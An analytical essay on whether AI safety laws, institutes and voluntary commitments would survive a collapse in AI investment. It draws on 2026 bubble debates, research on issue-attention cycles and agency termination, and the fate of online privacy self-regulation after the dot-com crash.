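# Would AI safety policy survive a collapse in AI investment?

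## What a collapse would mean and which AI safety policies it could reach

AI safety policy means the laws, public bodies, voluntary commitments and outside work that aim to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Nearly all of it dates from after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and it developed during a very large investment boom. If investors lost faith in AI, some of that policy might disappear along with the investment, while other parts might continue as before or even gain support.

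Whether each AI safety policy would survive a collapse depends largely on what keeps it in place. A statute, such as the European Union's AI Act, stays in force until a legislature changes it. A public body without a statute of its own, such as the UK AI Security Institute, exists because ministers want it and fund it. Voluntary commitments, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, last as long as the companies choose to keep them. Donor-funded work by outside groups, such as the nonprofit METR's model testing, depends on continued donations.

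### Collapse and correction

A collapse here means that the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index heavy with technology companies, falls at least 50% below its peak within two years while the largest cloud companies' yearly capital spending drops by at least 30%. Capital spending, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets, in this case mostly data centres and the chips inside them. A correction is a fall in share prices of at least 10% that stops short of a collapse. The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 was a correction as of early December.

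The price threshold is mild compared with the last big technology crash. According to Baker (2026), in *After the AI Bubble Crashes*, the Nasdaq lost almost 80% after the internet boom of the 1990s, and the S&P 500, a broader index of large American companies, lost 50%. To recover, the Nasdaq had to rise almost fivefold and the S&P 500 had to double.

AI spending could fall far enough to meet the threshold for a collapse and still be very large. Goldman Sachs estimated AI-related capital spending in 2026 at about $765 billion, a figure that Wang and Chen (2026) cite in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, their review of the bubble debate. A 30% fall would leave about $535 billion a year. This gives only a sense of scale, because the Goldman figure does not cover exactly the same companies as the definition. With spending still around half a trillion dollars a year, any effect of a collapse on safety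 policy probably would not come from an end to AI development.

### Prices, spending, attention and capability

People who talk about an "AI crash" often conflate share prices, spending on AI, public attention to AI, and what AI systems can do. These often move together, but they don't have to.

Share prices can fall while use of AI grows. China's index of AI and technology shares dropped 40% in 2026, Baker notes, even as Chinese AI took a growing share of the world market. Spending on AI can also keep rising after share prices fall. John Higgins, chief markets economist at the research firm Capital Economics, concluded in March 2026 that the bubble in AI shares had already burst, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to train and run their models, so its revenue reflects other companies' spending, and it had meanwhile reported quarterly revenue 73% above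 the year before.

Public attention is harder to measure. The economist Paul Krugman remembers bars in the late 1990s showing the business channel CNBC instead of sport. In *bubbel trubbel*, a conversation recorded in November 2026, Krugman (2026) said he saw no comparable popular obsession with investing in AI, despite the huge investment. This is one person's impression, and it concerns attention to AI shares more than attention to AI itself. Still, it suggests that AI spending soared without the public excitement that accompanied the late-1990s boom. Model capabilities kept improving through the autumn of 2026 while shares in the companies behind the models fell.

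### Was AI in a bubble in 2026?

A collapse would surprise fewer people if AI shares were in a bubble, and economists spent much of 2026 arguing over whether they were. In finance the word means more than a fast rise in prices. Write the price of a share as

P = F + B

where F is the fundamental value (what the company's future profits are worth today) and B is the bubble, the part that buyers pay only because they expect to sell to somebody else for more. The trouble is that nobody can observe F. As Wang and Chen explain, a share that looks too expensive may have overexcited buyers, or it may have an analyst whose model left something out.

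The best evidence for a bubble concerns spending. Jared Bernstein, formerly President Biden's chief economic adviser, told Krugman that AI was "probably a bubble". He and his co-author Ryan Cummings had found that companies were spending far more than plausible projections of their earnings could support, and since they first wrote about it in October 2025 heavy borrowing had added to the worry. A condition that Wang and Chen set out shows why such a gap is hard to close. For the investment to pay, each year's AI revenue has to satisfy

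revenue ≥ capex / L + running costs + rK

where L is the number of years the equipment stays useful, K is the capital tied up in it and r is the return that capital has to earn. Put in the $765 billion and a useful life of five years, and the first term alone comes to $153 billion a year. With a life of three years it is $255 billion. That pays for a single year's purchases, before electricity, salaries or any profit.

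Krugman also worried about a precedent, because the internet was a very big technology but the companies that spent the most on it captured little of the gain. When NerdWallet, a personal-finance site, asked financial economists at more than a dozen American universities, over 75% called the AI boom a bubble. The poll was informal and most answers were anonymous, so it is best read as a gauge of mood. Gary Gensler, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said in November, "It's already a bubble" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*).

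People who doubt that there is a bubble point first to revenue. Nvidia took in $81.6 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, including $75.2 billion from data centres, according to Wang and Chen. Share prices also don't look extreme relative to expected profits. In mid-October 2026 the S&P 500 traded at 19.0 times analysts' forecast earnings for the next twelve months, according to *AI Bubble*, an investors' guide from the Shanghai business school CEIBS. The US Federal Reserve's November stability report found that this kind of ratio had fallen over the past year because expected earnings had risen, according to 樊 (2026), *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网*.

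But that ratio divides today's share price by forecast profits, and whether those profits will arrive is in dispute. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), a regular survey of financial risks, calls the earnings expectations for AI firms "very ambitious". If profits fall short of the forecasts, today's price will turn out to be more than 19 times earnings.

Jason Furman, who advised President Obama on the economy, gave Krugman a reason for humility that does not depend on such forecasts. In April 2017 he decided Tesla was a bubble because the market valued it above Ford and General Motors, though it made a tiny fraction as many cars. Tesla's shares have since risen about 2,000%. He also pointed out that a small chance of one AI company becoming enormously dominant can justify a very high price today. He would not be surprised by a bubble but would not bet on one.

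Wang and Chen take a middle position, seeing a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They worry most about privately held model developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-center projects, and least about profitable infrastructure suppliers. They also cite research on past booms in single industries, which found that a sharp rise in prices makes a crash more likely but doesn't necessarily lower the average return. On that evidence, it could be sensible for investors to own AI shares while governments plan for a crash. A bubble can also deflate without a collapse if profits grow enough to justify the prices.

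### What could set off a collapse

The cause matters because it shapes what legislators believe about AI once the money has gone.

Financing could fail while AI keeps improving. The investor Ruchir Sharma argues that the danger lies in the bond market, according to 虎嗅网's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), a Chinese summary of his *Foreign Affairs* article. If long-term interest rates rise far enough, credit tightens, AI companies can no longer pay for their expansion, and their shares plunge. The companies have made themselves more vulnerable to this. Debt issued for advanced computing reached $680 billion by October 2026, about five times the total for all of 2023, the Federal Reserve found. With guarantees and leases that have not started yet, the commitments may exceed $3 trillion, 信報's *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險* reported.

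Chip designers and cloud companies also invest in smaller firms that then buy their chips and services, which makes it difficult to tell how much demand is real. The Bank of England suspects that AI borrowing has grown large enough to push up interest rates around the world, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). If so, the boom is helping to raise the rates that Sharma thinks could end it.

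A collapse of this kind would provide almost no evidence about whether AI is dangerous. The systems would be as capable as before, and the argument for safety rules would be as strong or as weak as it was the previous month.

AI could also disappoint, in one of two ways. Models could stop getting better. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) based its crash scenario partly on a performance plateau, but progress in 2026 has made that claim out of date. Or models could keep getting better but earn too little. Furman observes that customers can easily switch chatbots and that last year's model is good enough for most purposes. There were signs of this in 2026. Landymore describes corporate customers who capped their AI spending or mixed in cheaper Chinese models, and The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market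 turmoil* (2026) reported that the ECB named competition from cheaper models as a threat to expected profits.

A true plateau in AI capabilities would weaken the case for rules against catastrophic risks from future systems. A shortage of profit would leave all those risks in place, and cheap, capable models might even spread them more widely. But both would look like AI failing, and legislators with little time for the subject may not tell them apart.

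Finally, regulation or an accident could frighten investors, though the evidence for this cause is the thinnest. Wang and Chen list export controls, copyright suits and model-safety rules among the things that can shift valuations, but admit that these are hard to model. The Federal Reserve's survey of financial risks gives a hint about accidents. In autumn 2026, 87% of respondents named AI as a salient risk, up from 50% in the May edition, and cyberattacks were among their reasons, 信報 reported. An accident would give the public a reason to want rules when the companies were least able to fight them. If a new safety rule set off the fall, critics would blame it, and repeal would look like the obvious remedy.

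### How a crash would reach policy

In the attention route, a collapse changes what people think of AI, which could push policy in either direction. Somebody who watches AI shares halve may decide that the technology was hype all along, and that laws against its worst dangers address imaginary risks. But losses also make people angry, and angry voters may want tougher rules. Baker reports that by the start of November 2026, progressives in the US House of Representatives had already drawn up a list of demands for the aftermath of a crash, the first of which was no bailouts for AI companies.

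A crash would reduce funding for safety work. Companies would cut staff, donors whose wealth is in AI shares would give less, and governments in a recession would look for savings. Baker considers a loss of $30 trillion to $40 trillion in American stock wealth. Households usually spend about three cents less a year for each dollar of stock wealth they lose, so consumption would fall by $900 billion to $1.2 trillion a year. Lower valuations of private companies would also hurt, because they affect employees' pay and the companies' ability to raise money.

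The lobbying route concerns the political power of AI companies. Poorer companies have less to spend on fighting rules, but they can plead hardship, which is difficult for a company valued at a trillion dollars. Their lobbying goals may also change. Chatham House expects AI companies to pursue more defence and national security contracts after a crash, and expects regulation to fragment further between a Chinese approach focused on civilian use and a Western one focused on military use. A company that depends on defence contracts has reason to care less about rules for consumer chatbots and more about exemptions for the military.

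### The no-crash baseline

Counting what disappears after a crash would not measure any of these effects, because institutions disappear in good years too. A new government closes an institute its predecessor was proud of. A company rewrites a promise that has become inconvenient. A forecast therefore needs two probabilities for the same period: the chance that an institution is lost or weakened after a crash, and the chance of the same thing without one, which is the no-crash baseline. The effect of the crash is the difference:

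effect = P(loss after a crash) − P(loss without a crash)

Some invented figures show why the baseline matters. Suppose a voluntary commitment has a 60% chance of being abandoned or ineffective three years after a crash, and a 50% chance over the same period without one. The crash adds only ten percentage points to a risk that was already high. Now suppose a statute has a 15% chance of being lost after a crash and a 3% chance without one. The statute is much safer than the commitment, but the crash adds twelve points to its risk and makes its loss five times as likely.

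Therise in total risk today from a possible crash is the difference multiplied by the chance of a crash. If that chance is one in five, the commitment's ten-point difference adds two points to its total risk. The difference can also be negative. If a serious accident sets off the crash and legislators respond by defending the statute, the statute is safer than it would have been without the crash.

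## What research on public attention says survives when interest fades

People usually lose interest in a political problem long before it is solved, and a crash could harm AI safety policy by making that happen sooner. Political scientists have studied what remains after interest fades. Some have counted how often governments abolish agencies and programmes, which gives a first estimate of how often AI safety policies would end without a crash.

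### The rise and fall of attention

According to Resources' *Environment an Enduring Concern*, the pollster George Gallup showed a sample of Americans ten national problems in 1965 and asked which three most needed the government's attention. Just 17% picked air and water pollution. When he asked again in April 1970, shortly after Earth Day, 53% did, though air and water quality had not changed nearly that fast.

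The American economist Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described a general pattern behind such surges and called it the issue-attention cycle. It has five stages:

1. A bad condition exists, and experts may already be alarmed, but the public hasn't noticed.
2. Something dramatic happens. The public becomes alarmed, and also confident that society can fix the problem quickly.
3. People gradually realise what a fix would cost, including sacrifices by large groups who benefit from things as they are.
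4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and avoid it, and others get bored. Meanwhile a newer problem is usually reaching its own moment of alarm.
5. The problem drifts into a "twilight realm" of lesser attention, with occasional revivals.

The last stage of Downs's cycle differs from the first because the government has usually created institutions, programmes and policies during the surge of interest. Downs claimed that these "almost always persist" and often keep having some effect. He also thought that a problem that had been through the cycle would continue to receive more attention and effort, on average, than one the public had never discovered.

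His example of persistence was the Office of Economic Opportunity, the agency behind President Johnson's War on Poverty, which still existed when he made his prediction in 1972. Congress replaced it with a smaller agency in 1975 and abolished that one in 1981, although some of the office's programmes, such as Head Start for young children, continued in other departments.

Downs thought that problems that go through the cycle generally meet three conditions to some degree. Most people don't suffer from the problem themselves, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it isn't exciting to watch (or has stopped being so). Catastrophic risk from AI meets the first condition in an extreme form, since the catastrophe hasn't happened to anybody. It probably meets the second as well, because many people find AI useful and some very rich companies sell it. The third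 is harder to apply because AI systems, unlike smog, keep changing, and a startling new ability or accident can restart the news coverage.

AI also fits badly with his assumption that conditions were usually at their worst before the public noticed them. That assumption makes fading interest less alarming. But if advanced AI is dangerous, the danger grows as the systems improve, and it could still be growing when public interest fades.

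### What happened to federal organisations after the peak

Downs based his model on his own reading of events. Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested it with data in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*. They also pointed out that Downs never made clear whether people realise the cost of a solution before or after the government acts. There may be no agency to abolish if they realise it beforehand, but if they realise it afterwards, the surge of interest has already produced an agency with staff, a budget and clients who stand to lose benefits.

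The two political scientists used the official manual of the US federal government to code all 2,071 organisational changes from March 1933 to July 1982. Each change was the start of a new organisation, the replacement of an existing one by one or more others with similar problems or clients (succession), or the abolition of one without replacement (termination). They classed an organisation that carried on with the same task as maintenance.

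Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade, but the peaks came at different times:

| Busiest decade | Policy areas |
|---|---|
| 1930s (from 1933) | Public works, agriculture, commerce |
| 1940s | Defence, international affairs, housing |
| 1950s | None |
| 1960s | Welfare, transport |
| 1970s (to mid-1982) | Education, health, energy, natural resources, economic policy, justice, environment |

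The peaks also roughly followed public opinion. Twelve of the areas came up in Gallup's polls on the country's most important problem. The government's organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of them, and in the decade after in four. Welfare was the only area where it peaked before public concern did.

After the peak, activity fell but stayed above its old level. In five policy areas where the data allowed a comparison, Peters and Hogwood found that it was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before. Much of the later activity was succession. In commerce, for example, successions rose from 38% of events in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s. One reason is that governments that build a lot in a hurry make mistakes they later have to fix.

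Their tables list 786 new organisations and 973 successions, which leaves 312 terminations, a figure they didn't print. The federal government therefore replaced organisations about three times as often as it abolished them outright. The environment, the subject Downs had written about, did worse, with 15 new organisations, 7 successions and, by subtraction, 11 terminations, all between 1970 and mid-1982. These numbers are small, and a minor office counts the same as a major agency. The Environmental Protection Agency, which dates from 1970, still exists.

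The 66% figure needs more caution. Education, one of the five areas, had its busiest decade at the end of the data, so there is no later period to compare. The unequal length of the "decades" matters a lot for transport, another of the five. Transport had 59 events in the nearly 27 years before its peak decade (2.2 a year) and 22 in the twelve and a half years after it (1.8 a year), so its yearly rate fell. Peters and Hogwood left housing out of the five, although it also peaked early enough for a comparison, and its activity was no higher after the peak than before.

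Even a sound figure would measure activity, not survival, because closing an agency counts as an event just as opening one does. A government can also reorganise offices without changing what they do, or change a policy without changing the organisation. The Army Corps of Engineers, for instance, greatly changed its approach to the environment while keeping almost the same structure. Counts by decade are also too coarse to show what happens in the two or three years after a shock, the period that matters most in a crash.

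### Enthusiasm and criticism

Downs wrote mainly about alarm over a problem, but the first wave of attention to a new technology is often excitement, which leads to different institutions. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones distinguished waves of enthusiasm, in which governments set up bodies to promote a technology, from waves of criticism, in which opponents break those bodies up.

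The policy monopoly is the central idea in the work of Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (2006) defines it as an institutional structure that controls policy in one area and rests on a powerful image of the subject. The image has to be simple and appeal to widely shared values. As long as outsiders accept the image or don't care, a small group of officials, experts and companies can run policy quietly. Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, adds that the insiders present the subject as dull or technical so that few other people want to join in.

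Civilian nuclear power in the United States is the standard example. In the 1950s people associated it with economic progress and expert knowledge, and the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated it. Opponents later replaced that image with one of danger and environmental damage. As the image changed, other politicians and agencies felt entitled to intervene, and the monopoly over nuclear policy began to collapse. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. This was a succession in Peters and Hogwood's terms, but the industry lost an agency that had promoted it. Similarly, early enthusiasm for pesticides and tobacco produced arrangements that helped those markets grow until critics broke the arrangements up.

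Baumgartner and colleagues argue that new institutions stay in place after the public stops paying attention and often set the terms of policy for a long time. Spending can also outlast the attention that produced it. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings on it rose together, and Congress passed a major crime law in 1968. The three measures then stopped moving together, yet federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972.

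But critics don't always win, even when they have a scandal to point to. In 2000 the environmentalist Larry Bohlen suspected that StarLink, a genetically modified maize that regulators had approved only for animal feed, was getting into human food. He sent taco shells to a laboratory, which found StarLink in them. Kraft recalled the shells nationwide, other companies recalled millions of boxes of similar products, and StarLink's developer, Aventis, faced losses estimated at $100 million. It later came out that the Environmental Protection Agency had known of the contamination since 1997.

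In *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, Nisbet and Huge (2006) used the StarLink affair to ask why plant biotechnology caused so little trouble in America, analysing coverage in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from 1978 to 2004. Press attention to plant biotechnology reached its highest peak during the affair, but was still modest compared with other science and food stories of the time. Editors mostly gave the story to business and science reporters, who treated it as a matter for industry and regulators. The disputed presidential election then took over the news. Polls found little or no effect on public concern, and regulation changed only slightly.

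Federal decisions in the late 1980s and early 1990s laid the groundwork for this calm by limiting official debate to a narrow set of short-term health and environmental questions, which excluded long-term risks and social effects. This industry-friendly arrangement was still largely in place when Nisbet and Huge wrote. An industry can therefore benefit from low public attention, provided that the rules already favored it when attention faded.

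AI doesn't fall neatly on one side of the distinction, because enthusiasm and alarm arrived together after ChatGPT and some of the resulting institutions combine the two. The founders of a government institute that tests models with developers' cooperation may see it as a safeguard, while a critic may see it as too close to the industry. If investors lost faith, a wave of criticism could lead governments to replace such a body with something harsher, which a simple count of surviving institutions would record as a loss.

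### How long public bodies last

Political scientists long believed that government agencies rarely shut down. Herbert Kaufman tested this in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) and found that only 15% of the federal agencies that existed in 1923 were gone by 1973, an average risk of about 0.3% a year.

His sample made agencies look more durable than they are, though. He looked at agencies that existed at two dates, so he missed every agency created and abolished in between. He also left out agencies outside the executive departments, and many of those he included dated back to the early republic and did things that no state can do without.

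Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, corrected this by following 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended. Lewis gives the share as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%. Dividing the terminations by the roughly 6,500 years of agency life in his data gives an average risk of about 3.9% a year, about twelve times Kaufman's rate.

Some of the difference comes from how the studies define an ending. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if the government eliminated it completely or if its name, location and functions all changed, even when staff and some of the work carried on. Peters and Hogwood would class many of his terminations as successions. For instance, when Congress eliminated the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to do the remaining work.

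Bodies that governments create in an emergency seem especially likely to close early. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, traced the 63 federal organisations created in Franklin Roosevelt's first term. Just over half closed within 12 years, or about 6% a year, and 16 still existed in 2007. Few closed in middle age. Political opponents cannot explain most of the closures, since 83% happened under a Democratic president and a Democratic Congress, the same party that had created the organisations.

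Established programmes can also be changed or ended. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003. According to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, they found remarkably high rates of cuts, alterations and eliminations, which rose when control of Congress changed party. The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, that they had found a 4% to 5% chance of a programme "mutating or dying" in each of its first ten years. At that rate, between a third and two-fifths of programmes would change fundamentally or disappear within a decade.

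Small annual risks are easier to judge after some multiplication. If the risk h is the same every year, the share still alive after t years is

S = (1 − h)^t

A risk of 2% leaves 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 94%, after three years. A risk of 6% leaves about 83%.

| Risk per year | Alive after 3 years | Alive after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (Kaufman's sample) | 99% | 97% |
| 2% | 94% | 82% |
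| 3.9% (Lewis's average) | 89% | 67% |
| 6% | 83% | 54% |

If a crash raised a body's annual risk of disappearing from 2% to 6%, its chance of disappearing within three years would rise from about 6% to 17%. That is an increase of about 11 percentage points, but the body would still probably survive the three years.

Lewis found that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. About half of the agency-years in his data belonged to statutory agencies, so the average risk of 3.9% a year splits very roughly into 2.5% for them and 5% for the rest. An agency's risk rose by about 67% under a president from a different party than the one in office when it was created. It more than tripled when control of both the House and the White House passed from one party to the other. In Britain between 1989 and 2012, ministers similarly tended to close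 executive agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially agencies in the news. An agency's performance against its targets made no difference to its chances of survival.

An agency's risk of being abolished also depends on its age. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, reanalysed the data and found that the risk starts low, peaks at around five years (between five and twelve in some of their models) and then mostly declines. Their explanation is that politicians need time to learn whether an agency is any good, and they learn mainly from rare and embarrassing failures. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, will turn five in late 2028. If it follows the American pattern, it is approaching its riskiest years regardless of what happens to share prices.

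The most useful result for a crash comes from Carpenter and Lewis, who found that higher unemployment went with more agency terminations, but larger deficits went with fewer. They had predicted the result for deficits because closing an agency costs money at first. The government has to pay severance, placate the people who used the agency, and usually find somebody else to do the work.

A recession raises both unemployment and the deficit, which have opposite effects on the risk of closure. By the study's estimates, three extra points of unemployment multiply the risk by about 1.77, while an extra $150 billion of deficit, in 1995 dollars, multiplies it by about 0.55. The combined effect is 0.97, or almost no change. The effects cancel this closely only because of the numbers chosen, and the deficit effect was weaker after adjustment for how many new agencies the government was creating at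 the time. Deficits have also grown far beyond the range in the study's data. Still, the estimates give no reason to expect that a recession alone would bring a wave of closures.

These rates may not apply well to AI, because they describe American federal bodies and Lewis left out research institutions, advisory commissions and offices too small to be listed in the government manual. Some AI safety bodies belong to these excluded groups. A small office inside a larger agency is presumably easier to close than the agencies he counted, so his average may be too optimistic for such offices. None of this research covers promises by companies.

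### Alive on paper

All these counts depend on visible, datable events, such as Congress abolishing an agency or a department merging two bureaus. A government can also hollow out a body by cutting its money, staff or enforcement until it achieves little, while leaving its name and legal powers alone. That leaves no date to record, so the body still counts as a survivor.

Carpenter and Lewis knew that deep budget cuts can cripple an agency without formally closing it, but they chose to leave such cases out. They argued that these cases are rare, that deep cuts often come before a formal closure anyway, and that the two would look much alike in a model. The omission is reasonable for a study covering half a century, which gives an underfunded agency time to be formally closed. It is a serious gap for a three-year forecast, because a body might spend all three years severely underfunded but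 still formally open.

Peters and Hogwood had a good reason to avoid budgets too, because spending changes with things unrelated to political interest, such as the number of people entitled to a benefit. But their choice has the same consequence.

The gap between the share of bodies that still exist and the share that still work could easily be larger than the effect of a crash on formal survival. If 94% of a group of bodies still exist after three years, but a fifth of those have lost most of their staff, only 75% of the group still exist and work. Name changes cause the opposite problem, because they look dramatic but may mean little. When the American and British governments renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025, neither change would have counted as a termination under Lewis's rules, and finding out whether the work had changed would have required looking at what the staff did.

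A law can also weaken without being repealed. Patashnik's 2008 book *Reforms at Risk* follows major American reforms after their enactment. Airline deregulation lasted, partly because it reshaped the industry and left few companies able or willing to go back. The 1986 tax reform closed many loopholes, but Congress gradually opened new ones. Patashnik argues that a reform lasts if it changes who has power and gives people reasons to invest in the new arrangement. By that standard, an AI safety law is more likely to last if companies have hired staff and built procedures around it before a crash comes.

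### Recessions and distant dangers

A collapse might also make people care less about AI risk by giving them something more urgent to worry about. We can't learn this from past recessions, because none of them happened when advanced AI was a public concern. The closest comparison is climate change, a slow danger whose harm is uncertain and mostly in the future.

Concern about climate change was high just before the financial crisis. *High Hopes and Bitter Disappointment* (Guber, 2020) describes 2007 as a very good year for activists who had pressed the issue for most of two decades. Then unemployment rose and concern fell. The economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen found in 2010 that when a state's unemployment rate went up, its residents searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". In national surveys, higher unemployment in a state also went with less belief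 that warming was happening and less support for policies against it. Many people appeared to change their minds about the facts as well as their priorities.

Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal reached a similar conclusion in 2012 from more than thirty years of opinion data. They thought economic insecurity explained the sudden drop in concern after 2008 better than the weather, media coverage or party politics did, and they expected concern to recover with the job market. If they were right, a recession reduces concern about a distant danger only temporarily.

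The finding is disputed. In 2017 Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz compared the answers of the same Americans before and after the downturn. They found little sign that concern had fallen more among people in economic trouble than among others, and thought signals from politicians were a likelier cause of the decline. Also, if concern peaked in 2007, the issue-attention cycle alone would predict a decline soon afterwards. If AI shares crashed after a peak in attention, it would be similarly hard to separate the effect of the crash from that of the cycle.

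The comparison is limited because many people would blame AI companies for an AI collapse, whereas nobody blamed the 2008 recession on the climate. Concern about lost savings and bailouts might rise while concern about dangerous future systems falls.

### Rival predictions for AI

Downs's claim about persistence implies that most laws and public bodies would survive a crash, with less attention and probably less money. Peters and Hogwood's data suggest that governments would replace or reorganise many of these bodies and abolish fewer. If so, most AI safety institutes would still exist two years after a crash, perhaps under new names, and anyone assessing how they were doing would need to check their budgets as well as count them.

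The history of nuclear power supports another prediction, that a collapse would lead to stricter rules. Investors' losses would damage the image of AI as progress, and critics would move decisions from specialist bodies into legislatures. Research showing that financial crashes tend to bring new regulation also supports this prediction. In this case, voluntary commitments could disappear because legislators had replaced them with binding rules.

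The history of plant biotechnology suggests that neither of these has to happen. AI could get less press coverage, specialists and companies could run policy among themselves, and light rules could stay light. Even a serious accident might then change little, particularly if a recession or a close election was taking up public attention. The climate research suggests that support for rules against distant dangers might fall while unemployment was high and recover later. The first two or three years after the collapse would then be the worst time for a law to come up for renewal.

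The termination studies imply that the crash matters less than who governs afterwards. Their findings are the best measured in this section, at least for American agencies, and suggest that bodies established by statute are more likely to survive than those that are not. A crash could still do damage if it led the government to lose the next election.

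## Online privacy and company accounting rules after the dot-com crash, 1998 to 2003

The crash in internet shares that began in March 2000 coincided with a change of government in Washington, so the period lets us compare the damage each can do to policy. Within a year the Nasdaq had lost more than half its value. Ten weeks after the crash began, federal regulators asked Congress for an online privacy law, but they never got one. Yet in July 2002, with shares still falling, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a strict law on company accounts and the firms that audit them, and no senator voted against it.

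### Regulators ask for a law, then stop asking

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, had been studying online privacy since 1995. It judged websites on whether they told users what data they collected (notice), let users refuse further uses of it (choice), let users see and correct it (access), and kept it safe (security). In the FTC's first survey, in 1998, 92% of a random sample of commercial websites collected personal information but only 14% disclosed anything about what they did with it, according to its report *Privacy Online* (2000).

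Congress responded that year with the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires websites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from children under 13. For everyone else, the FTC wanted the industry to regulate itself. It still held that view in July 1999, when its *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (1999) described web commerce as "booming". Mary Culnan of Georgetown University had just surveyed busy websites and found that only 10% posted disclosures that touched on all four practices.

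In early 2000, 88% of websites in a new random sample had some kind of privacy statement. This sample covered busier sites than the 1998 one, which probably explains part of the rise. But only 20% of the sites followed all four practices even in part, and only 42% of the most popular sites did. In May 2000 the commission voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a law.

The Nasdaq was already about a third below its peak, but neither side seems to have thought the boom was over. The majority described an online marketplace growing "at an exponential rate". Commissioner Orson Swindle wrote a 27-page dissent. The FTC's announcement (2000) quotes his warning that legislation could "severely stifle the thriving New Economy". Three days later, in *Prepared Statement on Privacy Online*, Swindle (2000) told Congress that the majority's report was "embarrassingly flawed". Thomas Leary, who dissented in part,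 accepted that some legislation was appropriate, but he thought clear notice would usually be enough and wanted the same rules for offline businesses.

Timothy Muris, President Bush's choice as FTC chairman, took over in June 2001. On 4 October, in *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, Muris (2001) said it was too soon for a general online privacy law. He had seen from a 1999 financial privacy law how badly such laws could work: "Acres of trees died to produce a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices." Like Leary, he saw little sense in regulating websites but not offline businesses. He also wanted to know what a law would cost, and he thought the FTC could do a great deal with existing laws.

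Two of these reasons involve the crash. Muris said that rules for websites alone had perhaps seemed attractive when internet commerce was "expanding almost limitlessly", and that slower growth made the cost of a law more important. But he put most weight on the power of existing law. Under him, the FTC dropped a particular law but remained interested in privacy. He planned to back up existing law with a 50% increase in the FTC's resources for privacy, and he proposed a national do-not-call list for telemarketing, which opened in 2003.

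Congress kept trying for another year. The bill that got furthest came from Ernest Hollings, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee. It would have required websites to get consent before collecting sensitive data such as income or medical records, let people opt out of other collection, and given them a right to sue. The bill had Republican co-sponsors, and Hollings used the crash to argue for it, saying that more trust would lead to more online spending and help a struggling industry (Gaudin, 2002, *Online Privacy Bill Stalls In Senate*).

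The industry opposed the bill. The day before the committee voted, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2002) complained that Congress was singling out the internet and predicted "great harm" to it. The committee approved the bill anyway, 15 to 8. Trent Lott, the Senate's Republican leader, then used a procedural rule to delay it, as California Healthline's *Lott Invokes Procedural Rule to Delay Online Privacy Bill in Senate* reported. By September it was waiting behind thirteen spending bills, an election and work on homeland security, and it expired when that Congress ended. Smith (2002), in *Internet Privacy*, a survey for Congress's research service, found that the only website privacy rules to pass since COPPA applied to the federal government's own sites.

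### Five schemes for self-regulation

While the FTC was deciding what to do, companies set up schemes to show that they could regulate themselves. *Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon 2011) traces what became of these schemes. It was written for the World Privacy Forum, a consumer research group that openly criticizes self-regulation. The table draws on this paper and on the Forum's membership lists.

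| Scheme | Began | Size before or early in the crash | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual Reference Services Group | June 1997 | 14 companies | Closed in September 2001 |
| Online Privacy Alliance | 1998 | More than 60 companies and associations | Last reported activity in November 2001; about 30 names still on its website in 2011 |
| BBBOnline privacy seal | 1998 | 244 companies by 2000 | Stopped taking applications in 2007; later numbers unknown |
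| Network Advertising Initiative | November 1999 | 12 companies in November 2000 | 5 companies a year later, 2 in 2002 and 2003; revived around 2008 |
| Privacy Leadership Initiative | June 2000 | Large firms including IBM, Ford and AT&T | Handed its work to others in mid-2002 |

Gellman and Dixon argue that companies built these schemes to avoid legislation and lost interest once the threat of it passed. The Individual Reference Services Group fits this explanation well. Its members, which sold information for identifying and locating people, said they were closing the group because the 1999 financial privacy law now regulated that information. But that law applied to financial institutions, which the members were not, and it had passed nearly two years earlier. The Privacy Leadership Initiative also fits, since its founders launched it a month after the FTC asked for a law and closed it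 nine months after Muris declined to ask for one.

The Network Advertising Initiative, a code for companies that track people across websites to choose which advertisements to show them, is a less clear case. Its membership fell from twelve to two, but the names in the World Privacy Forum's *The National Advertising Initiative* suggest that this was not a mass desertion, because several members had the same owner. NetGravity was part of DoubleClick, another member, and a single holding company, CMGI, owned AdForce, AdKnowledge, Engage and Flycast.

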